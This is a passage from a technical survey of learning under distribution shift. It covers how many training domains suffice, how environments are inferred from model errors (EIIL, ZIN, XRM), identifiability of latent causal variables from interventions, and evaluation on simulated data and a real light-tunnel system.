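The algorithm must be given the number of invariant features, and the theorem assumes unlimited data in each domain. Chen and colleagues note that a simpler algorithm needs only a constant number of domains under the same assumptions, but they consider it too brittle to use in other settings. Their main aim was to justify distribution-matching methods such as Deep CORAL, which had lacked guarantees of this kind.

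In all these results, the number of domains matters less than how they differ. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* gives a rank condition that requires every spurious direction to show up in some difference between domains. Comparing a hundred hospitals that differ only in their X-ray machines reveals nothing about a spurious feature linked to patients' ages. A few domains can be enough if the spurious variation has few dimensions. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) shows that adding domains reduces the number of examples needed from each, but never below a fixed minimum.

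### Doing acceptably well on most domains

The threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues applies to a predictor that must work in every possible domain, including ones where the spurious correlations reverse. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) studies an easier goal. The training domains are sampled at random from a distribution over domains, and the learner must have an error of at most τ on nearly all other domains from that distribution. The only assumption is that some available classifier has an error comfortably below τ on every domain.

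The number of domains needed depends on a quantity called the domain shattering dimension. A class of classifiers shatters a set of domains, at level τ with margin α, if for every way of dividing the set into two groups, some classifier in the class has error below τ − α on every domain in the first group and above τ on every domain in the second. The dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

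Suppose that τ is 30%, α is 4%, and the learner in the two-bit example has four rules to choose from: copy X1, copy X2, or predict the opposite of either. These rules shatter the pair made up of the first training domain and the test domain:

| Rule | Error in the first training domain | Error in the test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Copy X1 | 25% | 25% |
| Copy X2 | 10% | 90% |
| Opposite of X2 | 90% | 10% |
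| Opposite of X1 | 75% | 75% |

Shattering three domains takes at least eight rules, so the dimension is 2.

Dwork and colleagues prove that it is enough to choose the classifier with the lowest worst-case error over the training domains. With n training domains and dimension D, the share of domains on which its error exceeds τ is at most of the order of D(log n)²/n. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound for a slightly enlarged family of domains. Minimizing the average error, as ERM does, does not give the same guarantee. If one classifier has an error of 30% on every domain and another has 0% on half the domains and 50% on the rest, ERM chooses the second because its average error is 25%.

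This does not contradict the threshold, because a predictor can meet this goal while relying on a spurious feature. Suppose X2 agrees with Y at least 80% of the time in 999 hospitals out of 1,000 and only 10% of the time in the other. A random sample of 50 hospitals has a 95% chance of missing the exception. Copying X2 then has the lowest worst-case error in the sample, but it is wrong 90% of the time in the exceptional hospital. If one hospital in ten were an exception, the sample would almost certainly include some, and the learner would choose X1.

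The two results can also give similar numbers. Dwork and colleagues bound their dimension by a multiple of V·log(1/α), where V is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the classifiers can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers, V is one more than the number of features, so this worst-case bound also grows in proportion to the number of features. Their dimension can be far smaller when the domains resemble one another.

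### Inferring the domains from a model's errors

All these methods need domain labels, though not always for every example. On Waterbirds, ISR-Mean still reached 73.4% accuracy on the worst combination when only a tenth of the images had domain labels. When there are no domain labels, one option is to infer them.

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, use the errors of an ordinary model to do this. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

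1. Train a reference model, usually by ERM.
2. Keep this model fixed and divide the examples between two domains so that its IRMv1 penalty is as large as possible.
3. Use the inferred domains to train a new model by IRM or GroupDRO.

If the reference model in the two-bit example copies X2, the best division puts every example where X2 agrees with Y in one domain and every example where it disagrees in the other. This makes X2 look as unstable as possible, while X1 agrees with Y 75% of the time in both domains. On the coloured digits, IRM did better with domains inferred this way than with the original ones.

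The method works only if the reference model has learned the spurious feature. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that some such assumption is unavoidable, and their counterexample uses the pooled data of the two-bit example. At least two histories fit these data equally well:

- X1 is stable at 75%, and X2 agrees 90% of the time in one domain and 80% in the other.
- X2 is stable at 85%, and X1 agrees 80% of the time in one domain and 70% in the other.

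Both give the same joint distribution of X1, X2 and Y, so no algorithm that uses only the pooled data can be right in both cases. Lin and colleagues prove that the same ambiguity arises for essentially any pooled dataset of this kind.

They built a version of the coloured digits for each history and measured test accuracy in per cent:

| Method | Domain labels | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
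|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on the stable feature only | no | 72.1 | 85.0 |
| ERM | no | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | no | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

ERM relies mainly on colour in both versions. EIIL treats whatever ERM learns as spurious, which is correct in the first version and wrong in the second. Only IRM, which is given the domain labels, does well in both.

*Discovering environments with XRM* (2023) also infers domains from errors. It trains two classifiers on random halves of the data and makes each one imitate the confident mistakes the other makes on examples it was not trained on, which strengthens their reliance on spurious correlations. Their mistakes then determine the domain labels. According to the paper, methods trained with these labels perform as well as those trained with human annotations. The result of Lin and colleagues also applies here, so this success depends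 on the classifiers' mistakes reflecting a spurious feature rather than a stable one.

### Using a record of time or place

Lin and colleagues resolve the ambiguity with an auxiliary variable, such as the time or place at which each example was recorded. Their method, ZIN, trains a network to divide the examples into domains using only this variable. The penalty for a division is the extra loss from using one classifier for all domains instead of a separate one for each. ZIN trains the network to find the division with the largest penalty, while training the feature map to keep both the loss and the penalty small.

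ZIN provably selects the right features from a list of candidates if two conditions hold, along with some technical assumptions. The auxiliary variable must contain no further information about Y once the invariant features are known, and every spurious feature must be unstable under some division of the data based on that variable. If either condition fails, ZIN can drop an invariant feature or keep a spurious one. EIIL breaks the first condition because it assigns each example to a group separately. It can group the examples by whether X1 agrees with Y, which makes even a stable feature look unstable.

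In a simulation where a spurious correlation weakened over time, ZIN used the time index and reached 85.4% in the worst test domain. IRM with the true domains reached 85.5%, compared with 57.3% for ERM and 16.8% for EIIL.

The choice of auxiliary variable made a large difference on real data. In one task, models detected smiles in photographs where smiling was correlated with gender. With one annotation as the auxiliary variable, such as whether the person looked young, ZIN's accuracy in the worst test domain was 47.6%, the same as ERM's. With seven annotations, it was 67.3%, still below the 75.0% of IRM, which was given gender. In another task, models trained on satellite data from outside Africa classified land cover in Africa. ZIN scored 66.1% with location as the auxiliary variable and 62.5% with climate. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to climate carrying information about land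 cover, which violates the first condition. EIIL did well on this task, at 64.8%.

More recent work also depends on such assumptions or aims for a different guarantee. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) motivates its search for diverse domains by assuming that an invariant feature map exists. Its formal guarantees do not rely on that assumption, so they cannot show that the method finds such a map.

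*Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning Under Mixed Shifts* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) addresses rare examples within each domain, which an average over the domain can hide. The method gives difficult examples more weight, and uses the same weights for the prediction loss and the invariance penalty. In the hardest of three simulations with known domains, its accuracy on the worst group was 68.4%, compared with 60.5% when only the prediction loss was weighted. When the domains are unknown, the method infers them from auxiliary variables, much as ZIN does, so it presumably needs variables that meet similar conditions.

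## Recovering latent causal variables

Causal representation learning tries to recover the latent variables rather than only an invariant predictor. Let Z = (Z1, …, Zd) be the latent variables and g the mixing function, so that the observation is X = g(Z). In most of this work, g is the same in every domain and maps different latent values to different observations. A learner that knew g could therefore compute Z from X, but g is unknown.

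### What robust prediction determines

Bing and colleagues prove that invariance alone cannot recover Z, even under conditions that strongly favour the learner. In their setting, the target is Y = f(Z) + noise, and Y causes none of the latents. For every combination of latent values, an intervention in some domain fixes Z at those values. The learner has unlimited data and looks for the predictor with the lowest worst-case squared error over all domains.

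If the learner could observe Z, this would determine f. Suppose a candidate f′ differs from f at some point a. In the domain that fixes Z at a, the error of f′ is

(variance of the noise) + (f(a) − f′(a))²

The error of f is only the variance of the noise, in every domain, so no other function has a worst case as low.

When Z is hidden, the learner has to choose both a feature map Φ and a function f′ on top of it. By the same argument, f′(Φ(x)) must equal f(g⁻¹(x)) for every x that can occur. But this determines only the composition. Take any invertible function Ψ on the latent space, and let Φ = Ψ∘g⁻¹ and f′ = f∘Ψ⁻¹. Then

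f′(Φ(x)) = f(Ψ⁻¹(Ψ(g⁻¹(x)))) = f(g⁻¹(x))

Every Ψ gives the same predictions and the same errors in every domain, so the learner cannot tell which one it has.

Assuming that f is linear and requiring f′ to be linear too does not restrict Ψ enough to recover the latent variables, even when there are only two. If Y = Z1 + noise, the feature map can output Z1 and Z2³, and Y is still linear in the output. If Y = Z1 + Z2 + noise, the map can output Z1 + Z2 and (Z1 − Z2)³. These two numbers determine Z1 and Z2, and Y is still linear in them, but neither is a latent variable. With d latents, the linearity of f constrains one direction in the latent space and leaves the other d − 1 free. Bing and colleagues suggest that each direction would need a separate constraint, possibly from a target with at least d components. Assuming a linear mixing function is not enough by itself either, because Ψ can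 still be any invertible matrix.

Prediction is unaffected because it uses only the composition. The theorem also covers only what a learner can infer from errors in predicting Y. The methods below use other evidence, mainly how the distribution of X changes between domains.

### Levels of identifiability

Latent variables have no given names or units, so recovering them always leaves some ambiguity. Suppose an image shows a ball with horizontal position Z1, height Z2 and brightness Z3. The table lists the usual levels of recovery.

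| Latents identified up to | Meaning | Features a learner might find |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation and rescaling | Each feature is one latent times a constant, in an unknown order | 2·Z3, −Z1, 5·Z2 |
| Permutation and relabelling | Each feature is an invertible function of one latent | Z3³, −Z1, Z2 + Z2³ |
| A linear map | Each feature is a weighted sum of latents, and the whole map is invertible | Z1 + Z2, Z1 − Z2, Z1 + Z3 |
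| Mixing within a block | A group of features determines a group of latents and depends on no others | Z1 + Z2³ and Z2, for the position block |

Many papers also allow an added constant at the first and third levels. Recovery up to permutation and rescaling implies recovery at all the other levels. Recovery up to a linear map can still mix a cause with its effect, so it is not enough to identify the causal graph.

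*Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to move up these levels. If every latent forms its own block, recovery by blocks becomes recovery up to permutation and relabelling. If the mixing function and the learner's decoder (which turns features back into observations) are polynomials of the same degree p, any nonlinear ambiguity reduces to a linear one.

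The second step has a short proof if the coefficient matrix of the mixing polynomial has full column rank. Every product of latents up to degree p is then a weighted sum of the observed variables. The decoder makes each observed variable a polynomial of degree at most p in the learned features, so Zᵢ and Zᵢᵖ are too. If Zᵢ had degree 2 or more, Zᵢᵖ would have degree at least 2p, which exceeds the limit of p, so Zᵢ must be linear in the features.

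### What other kinds of data add

Yao and colleagues derive 30 published identification results from one argument. It assumes prior knowledge that certain datasets agree on some property of certain latents, such as their values or distribution. This agreement defines an equivalence relation between latent vectors, much like the one that defines the fibres of a feature map. The learner selects features that agree on the same property and keep all the information about those latents. The selected features recover the shared latents as a block if any feature that depended on another latent would break the agreement.

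The table summarizes the main cases. A perfect intervention removes a variable's dependence on its causes, while an imperfect one changes the variable's mechanism but can leave it dependent on those causes.

| Data | What stays the same | Main further assumptions | What the learner recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired views of one scene | Values of the shared latents | Known which views share latents | Shared latents, as a block |
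| One imperfect intervention per latent | Distribution of latents not downstream of the target, and some slopes of the log-density | Targets known in causal order, or restrictions on the mixing function or causal model | Each latent up to relabelling, and usually only which latents are upstream of which |
| Two perfect interventions per latent | Target of each pair | The two interventions differ enough | Each latent up to relabelling, and the graph |
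| Time series with actions | How unaffected latents depend on the previous step | No effects within a time step | Unaffected latents as a block, and the affected ones if independent of them given the previous step |
| Domains with some stable latents | Distribution or range of the stable latents | Polynomial mixing and varied domains | Stable latents, up to a linear map within the block |

Paired views are the simplest case. If someone photographs a table before and after moving a cup, most latent variables have exactly the same value in both pictures. Researchers often call such data counterfactual, but Yao and colleagues object that both pictures show events that really happened.

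With interventions, the useful quantity is the log-density of the latents. For the chain Z1 → Z2 → Z3, it is

log p(Z1) + log p(Z2 | Z1) + log p(Z3 | Z2)

An intervention on Z2 changes only the middle term. The distribution of Z1 stays the same because Z1 is upstream. The distribution of Z3 generally changes, but the slope of the log-density with respect to Z3 does not, because the middle term does not contain Z3. So one intervention gives information about latents upstream and downstream of its target, and interventions on all the latents can separate them one by one.

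A second perfect intervention on Z2 gives more direct evidence. The log-densities in the two intervened domains differ by a function of Z2 alone. The mixing function contributes the same factor to the density of X in both domains, so this factor cancels in their ratio. If the two interventions make Z2 normal with variance 1 and means 0 and 1, the log of the density ratio at any image is ½ − Z2. The learner can estimate this ratio by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart, and so recover Z2 up to a sign and an additive constant.

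However, the learner must find out which two domains share a target. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) prove in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* that, for single-variable interventions, knowing which domains share a target is the same as knowing all the targets, apart from the names of the variables. They consider this knowledge unrealistic when the variables are unknown.

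In time series, an action at each step changes the dynamics of some latents, and the rest follow their usual dynamics. Even the unaffected latents can change value between steps, so the learner compares the rule that links each step to the previous one. If latents also affect one another within a time step, existing results require actions that cut those links.

### When a stable distribution is not enough

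Yao and colleagues' argument depends heavily on the condition that no feature involving another latent variable could have the same invariance. They argue that, for interventions, this condition is equivalent to the standard assumption that the intervention changes the slope of the target's log-density almost everywhere, but a simple example satisfies that assumption and violates their condition.

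Suppose Z1 and Z2 are independent normal variables with variance 1. Z1 has mean 0 in both domains, and an intervention moves the mean of Z2 from 0 in the first domain to 1 in the second. This changes the slope of Z2's log-density at every point. But (Z2 − ½)² has the same distribution in both domains, because Z2 − ½ has mean −½ in the first and ½ in the second. The feature Z1 + (Z2 − ½)² therefore also has the same distribution in both domains, as Z1 does. A feature map that outputs this feature together with Z2 loses no information about the input, so requiring the map to allow reconstruction of the input does not rule it out. Separating the two latents requires more domains or a restriction on the feature map.

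*Multi-Domain Causal Representation Learning via Weak Distributional Invariances* (Ahuja, Mansouri and Wang, 2024) restricts the mixing function to polynomials in most of its results. The learned features are then weighted sums of the latents, and in the example any weight on Z2 would shift the feature's mean. When many latents are unstable, their changes can cancel in a weighted sum, as in the stable sum of unstable features described earlier. The paper rules this out with many random interventions, each on two latents at once. The number of domains it shows to be sufficient is large, roughly 1,000 for ten latents at 95% confidence. It also requires every effect of an unstable latent to be unstable.

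A weaker form of stability, in which only a feature's range stays constant across domains, is enough if the domains differ suitably. Suppose that Z1 ranges from 0 to 1 in both domains, while Z2 ranges from 0 to 1 in one and from 0 to 2 in the other, and that every combination of values can occur. The range of aZ1 + bZ2 has width |a| + |b| in the first domain and |a| + 2|b| in the second, so a feature with a constant range must have b = 0. This reasoning does not require all the data to share one causal graph. Ahuja and colleagues give the example of a cat that chases a dog in one picture and runs away from it in another. But for ranges of arbitrary shape, the theorem requires a suitable pair of domains for every combination of signs of the weights, so the number of domains grows as 2^(d+1). Further assumptions about the shape reduce this to about d.

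### A linear case worked by hand

When everything is linear, an intervention on one latent leaves a simple trace in the covariances of the observations. Take two latents and two observed variables:

- Z1 ← noise
- Z2 ← Z1 + noise
- X1 = Z1 + Z2
- X2 = Z1 + 2·Z2

The noise terms are standard normal, and the learner sees only X1 and X2. Solving the last two equations gives Z1 = 2X1 − X2 and Z2 = X2 − X1, so the noise in Z2 is Z2 − Z1 = 2X2 − 3X1. Apart from a constant, −2 times the log-density of X is the sum of the squared noise terms, each divided by its variance:

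(2X1 − X2)² + (2X2 − 3X1)² = 13X1² − 16X1X2 + 5X2²

The learner can estimate the right-hand side from the inverse of the covariance matrix. But that side can be written as a sum of two squares in infinitely many ways, so the learner cannot recover the latents from one domain alone.

Now suppose that a second domain halves the variance of the noise in Z1. The first square then counts twice, and the sum becomes

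17X1² − 20X1X2 + 6X2²

Subtracting the first expression from the second leaves 4X1² − 4X1X2 + X2², which is (2X1 − X2)². The corresponding matrix has rank one, so the expression is the square of a single linear term, which is unique up to sign. The learner has therefore found 2X1 − X2, which is Z1. With 50 latents, the difference would still be a single square.

Halving the variance of the noise in Z2 instead leaves (2X2 − 3X1)², which reveals Z2 − Z1. This difference is the noise in Z2, and it mixes Z2 with its cause, Z1. A perfect intervention on Z2 removes this ambiguity by making Z1 and Z2 uncorrelated. Once the learner has recovered Z1, it can find the combination of X1 and X2 that is uncorrelated with Z1 in that domain, which is X2 − X1, or Z2.

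### Fewer domains and finite samples

If each intervention affects only one latent, the learner needs at least about as many domains as latents. Intervening on several latents at once could reduce the number of domains needed, but then several squares change together, and the learner can no longer recover each one separately.

In *Beyond identifiability*, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) use a different trace of the interventions. They assume that mixing is linear and that interventions set the targeted latents to zero. Each observation is then a sum of the mixing matrix's columns, each weighted by the value of its latent. Setting a latent to zero removes its column from the sum, so the data from that domain lie in the smaller space spanned by the remaining columns.

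Suppose there are six latents and four intervened domains, and each latent is active in a different pair of domains. Each domain then has three active latents, and its data fill a three-dimensional space. The spaces for any two domains meet in a line, spanned by the mixing matrix column of the one latent active in both. The six pairs of domains give all six columns, and inverting the matrix recovers the latents up to order and scale. The learner does not need to know the intervention targets in advance, because they can be inferred from the dimensions of the intersections.

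In general, the number of domains needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of latents. If there are 20 domains and each latent is active in ten of them, there are enough combinations for 184,756 latents. Lee and colleagues point out that no method can improve on logarithmic growth in general, even when the latents are observed and the targets are known.

To find the causal graph, they use two more datasets that have no interventions on the latents but differ in the variances of the noise terms. If no two of these variances change by the same factor between the datasets, the noise terms are the only combinations of latents that are uncorrelated with one another in both. Each noise term is a latent minus a weighted sum of its direct causes, so the latents with non-zero weights are the direct causes.

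Most identifiability results assume unlimited data, but Lee and colleagues also bound the error for finite samples. Let n be the total number of observations, p the number of observed variables and r the largest number of active latents in any domain. If the noise levels and the mixing matrix are well behaved, the error in the mixing matrix, averaged over its columns, is of the order of

√(r·log(pn)/n)

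Apart from the logarithm, this is the usual n^(−1/2) rate, whereas an earlier bound for single-variable interventions shrank only as n^(−1/4). The estimated graph is correct with high probability if every non-zero coefficient exceeds a constant times d·√(log(pn)/n), so the required sample size grows roughly as the square of the number of latents.

The conditions are hard to meet. Lee and colleagues suggest using data from experiments that edit several genes at once, but their model assumes that the intervention silences its targets completely and that there is no measurement error. If a gene kept a tenth of its normal activity, its column would not disappear from the covariance matrix, and the method would have to treat its small contribution as zero.

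### Invariance without a causal meaning

In these examples, interventions create the patterns that reveal the latents. Yao and colleagues argue that the patterns do not have to come from interventions, and they tested this with an artificial change called a "nintervention". In the chain Z1 → Z2 → Z3, they replaced Z2 with a new variable that is independent of Z1 and Z3, but let Z3 keep responding to the old Z2. This makes no sense as a causal intervention, because the new Z2 has no effect on anything. But it leaves the distribution of Z1 and Z3 unchanged, whereas a real intervention on Z2 would generally change the distribution of Z3.

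They mixed the three latents with a nonlinear network and trained a feature map whose selected features had to keep the same distribution. Those features explained 86% of the variation in Z1, 87% in Z3 and 7% in Z2. This supports their claim that a method can recover latents from a non-causal invariance. But the test used only three simulated latents, and given the counterexample above, the result may partly depend on the kinds of functions networks tend to learn.

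The artificial change is not enough to learn the graph, because it cuts the link from Z2 to Z3 and so gives no information about how Z2 affects Z3. According to Yao and colleagues, learning the graph requires either real interventions or assumptions about the form of the causal mechanisms. Pairs of perfect interventions on every latent determine the graph. Imperfect interventions generally show only whether one latent is upstream of another, not whether the effect is direct, even if the causal model is linear. With sparsity assumptions on the graph and polynomial mixing, imperfect interventions can be enough to determine the full graph. Another option is to assume that each latent is an invertible function of a sum, in which one term depends on the latent's causes and the other is independent noise.

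If no known invariance applies to a latent, the data do not identify it in general. An exception is when the remaining latents are independent of the recovered ones and the feature map keeps all the information in the input. The framework also does not cover results that rely on sparse causal links or on many varied distributions with nothing in common. Those results need separate proofs.

### Unknown interventions and nonlinear mixing

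Ng and colleagues drop most of the assumptions about interventions. Any number of latents can change in each domain, the changes can be perfect or imperfect, and the learner does not know which latents change. The mixing function can be any smooth invertible function. They do assume that each latent is a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise, that the domains vary enough, and that independences reflect the causal graph.

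Their proof uses the curvature of the log-density, its second derivative with respect to one latent. A latent with no effects appears only in its own term. In the chain Z1 → Z2 → Z3, the term for Z3 is

−(Z3 − f(Z2))²/(2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise in Z3. The curvature with respect to Z3 is −1/σ², a constant. Z2 also appears in this term, through f. If f is nonlinear, the curvature with respect to Z2 generally depends on the values of Z2 and Z3. Constant curvature is therefore a sign that a latent comes last in the causal order.

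The learner cannot compute these curvatures directly because it does not observe the latents. Instead, it looks for a latent model that reproduces the distribution of X in every domain:

1. Among the models that fit, choose one with the fewest links in the undirected graph that joins latents with a direct dependence.
2. Take a latent with no effects in that model, and fix its links to its direct causes.
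3. Repeat with the remaining latents, keeping the links already fixed.

With enough varied domains, this recovers the whole causal graph. Earlier work in the same setting used only second derivatives and recovered the undirected graph, but not the direction of every edge. The extra information requires more domains. The formula of Ng and colleagues gives a minimum of 14 domains for a chain of three latents and 56 for a chain of ten. If all the mechanisms are linear in every domain, the third derivatives vanish and the theorem does not apply.

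Some mixing between latents remains. Each feature can depend on a latent and its "surrounding parents", which are direct causes of that latent that also directly cause all of its effects. In the chain, Z1 and Z2 have none and are identified up to relabelling. Z3 has no effects, so its cause Z2 counts as a surrounding parent, and the learner may find Z3 + Z2 instead of Z3. This substitution keeps the graph and changes only the mechanism, which the model already allows to vary. Ng and colleagues first claimed that their result was stronger than an earlier one for known pairs of interventions, but they withdrew this comparison in a revised version of the paper. Both results leave the same ambiguity, and theirs needs less knowledge of the interventions.

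### Predicting new combinations of interventions

Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, describe the remaining ambiguity in a way that covers many of these settings. Each dataset has an attribute a, such as a domain, an intervention or a drug, which determines the distribution of the latents. The mixing function does not depend on a. The central quantity is the change in log-density relative to a baseline attribute a₀:

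Δₐ(z) = log p(z | a) − log p(z | a₀)

Yi and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, if two models agree on the distribution of X for every observed attribute, then an invertible map τ of the latent space links them. The map carries the baseline distribution of one model to that of the other and satisfies Δ′ₐ(z) = Δₐ(τ(z)) for every observed a, where Δ′ belongs to the second model. What the data identify therefore depends on which maps τ satisfy these conditions within the chosen class of models.

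In their main example, p(z | a) is proportional to q(z)·exp(f(a)·z), where q is a fixed function and f(a) is a vector. Δₐ is then linear in z, apart from a constant. If the vectors f(a) − f(a₀) span the latent space, τ must also be linear, up to an added constant. With k latents, this requires at least k + 1 attributes, including the baseline a₀. If the vectors span only a subspace, the data identify only the projection of the latents onto it, up to a linear map. For example, with three latents and two independent vectors, the data identify a two-dimensional projection and leave the remaining direction undetermined.

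The same quantity, Δ, shows when a model can predict the effect of an untested combination of interventions. Suppose drug A changes the mechanism of Z1 and drug B changes the mechanism of Z2. If giving both drugs makes both changes and no others, Δ for the combination is the sum of the Δs for each drug, because each drug changes a different term of the log-density. Any two models that agree on the baseline and on each drug alone therefore also agree on the combination. They can agree even if their latents differ by a complicated map τ, so predicting the combination does not require fully recovering the latents.

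The result extends to interactions. If ten treatments interact only in pairs, data on the 56 combinations of at most two treatments, including no treatment, determine the distributions for all 1,024 combinations. But without an assumption like this about how unseen attributes relate to observed ones, a model can fit all the observed data and predict anything for a new attribute. The theory also assumes that every latent value has a positive density under every attribute. This excludes interventions that fix a latent at a single value, such as those in the theorems of Bing and colleagues and of Lee and colleagues.

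### Training the estimators

Most of these methods train an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that computes features and a decoder that reconstructs the input from them. The loss has the form

reconstruction error + λ × penalty

The reconstruction error discourages the encoder from discarding information, and the penalty enforces the known invariance on selected features. For paired views, the penalty is usually the squared distance between the shared features of the two views. For time series, it typically measures how far the encoder's output is from a prediction based on the previous step. For interventions, one method generates the data an intervention should produce and compares them with the real data using maximum mean discrepancy, the penalty on feature distributions described earlier.

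Ahuja and colleagues first train an autoencoder on the raw inputs with the reconstruction error alone, then train a second one on its features with the penalty. One penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy between domains, and another compares the smallest and largest values of each selected feature. The table shows how well a linear model could predict the stable and unstable latents from the selected features when training used both penalties. The values are R², so a perfect result would be 1 for the stable latents and, if the two groups of latents were independent, 0 for the unstable ones.

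| Data | Domains | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear mixing | 2 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Linear mixing | 16 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Polynomial mixing | 2 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Polynomial mixing | 16 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Images of balls | 2 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Images of balls | 16 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

Sixteen domains, far fewer than the theorems require, were enough for good recovery with linear and polynomial mixing. Separation was less clean for images, where the first stage isn't guaranteed to produce features linearly related to the latents. On coloured digits without labels, increasing the number of domains from 2 to 16 left digit prediction accuracy at about 74% and lowered the R² for colour from 0.73 to 0.28, so the features still contained some colour information that they should have excluded. With 16 domains and maximum mean discrepancy as the only penalty, the R² for colour was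 above 0.6.

The theorems assume that training satisfies every constraint exactly, but gradient descent only reduces a weighted sum of errors. If λ is too large, the selected features can collapse to constants, as predictors did under IRMv1, while the other features do the reconstruction. If λ is too small, unstable latents remain in the selected features. In theory, the learner can find the number of stable latents by starting with all the features selected and dropping one at a time until an exact solution exists. In practice, the penalty rarely reaches zero, so it can be unclear when to stop.

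Learning the graph adds a discrete search. Ng and colleagues' procedure selects the model with the fewest links among those that fit the data. Their implementation instead trains a variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a distribution over the latents, together with a table of possible causal links. It penalizes the number of links, but this does not guarantee the sparsest model. They also left out the penalty that keeps later rounds consistent with earlier ones, and found that the simpler version worked well. In their simulations with three latents, the plots showed a clear match for the first two and a blurrier one for the third, as the theorem predicts.

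The method of Lee and colleagues avoids gradient descent, but it has to test whether estimated spaces intersect. With finite samples, two estimated spaces almost never share an exact line, so the method uses a threshold to count the directions they nearly share. If two columns of the mixing matrix are almost parallel, the count can be wrong. The method then assigns the wrong targets to the interventions and computes the wrong columns from them.

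Such failures are hard to detect from the training loss. The decoder can undo any invertible scrambling of the latents, so a wrong representation can reconstruct the inputs perfectly. A feature such as Z1 + (Z2 − ½)² can also satisfy the invariance penalty exactly. Researchers can compare the features with the true latents in simulations, but with real data they need separate measurements of at least some of the latents.

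## Tests of latent-variable recovery on real systems

Real datasets rarely include measurements of the latent variables, because anyone who could measure them would have little reason to infer them from pixels. Researchers therefore usually test a method on simulated data, often designed to fit the method's assumptions. *TRACE* (2026) uses simulated images of a cart balancing a pole. This setting satisfies the new method's identifiability conditions but violates those of an earlier method. The new method scored 0.97 out of 1 on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but the score excluded the two velocities, which a single image does not show. Such tests can confirm a theorem, but they reveal little about how well a method works on images from a real camera.

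### Scoring recovery

The usual score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average absolute correlation between latents and features after each latent is paired with a different feature to make that average as high as possible. Recovery up to order and scale gives an MCC of 1. If a feature is the cube of a normally distributed latent, no information is lost, but the ordinary correlation is only 0.77. For nonlinear relations, researchers therefore often use rank correlation, which would be 1 in this case.

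Another common score is the R² for predicting each latent from the features. It can be high even when the features mix the latents. *CausalVerse* (2025) provides about 200,000 realistic simulated images, along with video, whose true latents are known. In one test on this benchmark, *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) reports an R² of 0.92 and an MCC of 0.36 for the same features.

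The structural Hamming distance counts the links that differ between the estimated and true causal graphs. A reversed link counts as one error or two, depending on the convention. The light-tunnel test described below counts it as two.

MCC and R² are misleading when the latents are correlated, as causally related variables usually are. Suppose Z1 has variance 1 and Z2 is 3·Z1 plus independent noise of variance 1. A feature map that outputs Z1 twice doesn't recover any of the noise in Z2. Yet its second feature has a correlation of 0.95 with Z2, so its MCC is 0.97. If the latents were independent, its MCC would be 0.5.

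Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, propose a score called T-MEX that accounts for these correlations. For each feature and each latent, it tests whether the two are still dependent given all the other latents. The score is the number of test results that differ from the theory's predictions, so lower is better. In a simulation, they trained a feature that should depend only on Z1 and compared it with two worse versions.

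| Feature | R² for Z1 | R² for Z2 | R² for Z3 | Average T-MEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Poorly trained | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1.18 |
| Well trained, then mixed with Z2 and Z3 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 2.00 |

R² for Z2 and Z3 is lower in the last row than in the first, so the deliberately mixed feature appears to separate Z1 from the other latents better than the clean one. T-MEX ranks the features correctly. It also tracked the error in causal effect estimates that used each feature to adjust for Z1. However, computing T-MEX requires the true latents.

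Graph distance has a similar weakness. Yao and colleagues show that it can be zero even when the features mix several latents, so a low distance is weak evidence of recovery without a check on the latents themselves.

### A light tunnel with known causes

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, knew the true values of the latents because they set them. Their device, a light tunnel, has a lamp at one end, a camera, several light sensors and two rotating polarizing filters. A computer sets the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles θ1 and θ2 of the filters. These five inputs are the latents, and the images and sensor readings are the observations. The computer drew the inputs from causal models that suited each method, so the experiment tests assumptions about the mixing function but not about the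 latent causal model.

Pixel values are roughly proportional to the lamp settings until the camera overexposes. The filters scale the light by a factor proportional to cos²(θ1 − θ2) + β, where θ1 and θ2 are the filter angles and β accounts for light that leaks through crossed filters. A network trained with the true inputs as labels recovered all five from new images, so the images contain the necessary information.

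Gamella and colleagues also built a noise-free simulator that turns the same inputs into images and sensor readings. If a method succeeds on the simulated data but fails on the real data, the real mixing function is the likely cause. They tested one method from each of three families.

| Method | Score | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | MCC (ideal: 1) | 0.29 | 0.89 |
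| Contrastive | Graph distance (ideal: 0) | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS | Average R² for each input from its own features (ideal: 1) | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| CITRIS | Highest R² for an input from another input's features (ideal: 0) | 0.62 | 0.64 |

**Contrastive learning from interventions**, a method by Buchholz and colleagues, uses one ordinary domain and, for each latent, a domain where an intervention shifts only that latent. Gamella and colleagues gave it 10,000 images from each of the six domains. On simulated images, it recovered the latents fairly well, and its graph was wrong by the equivalent of one link. On real images, it failed to recover the latents, and its five runs produced very different graphs.

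The method probably fails because its implementation assumes that the same inputs always produce the same image. In the real system, the lamp flickers and the camera adds noise, and the filter angles change the relative strength of both. Gamella and colleagues suggest that this noise makes the interventions hard to detect in the latent space. Adding realistic noise to the simulator would test this explanation.

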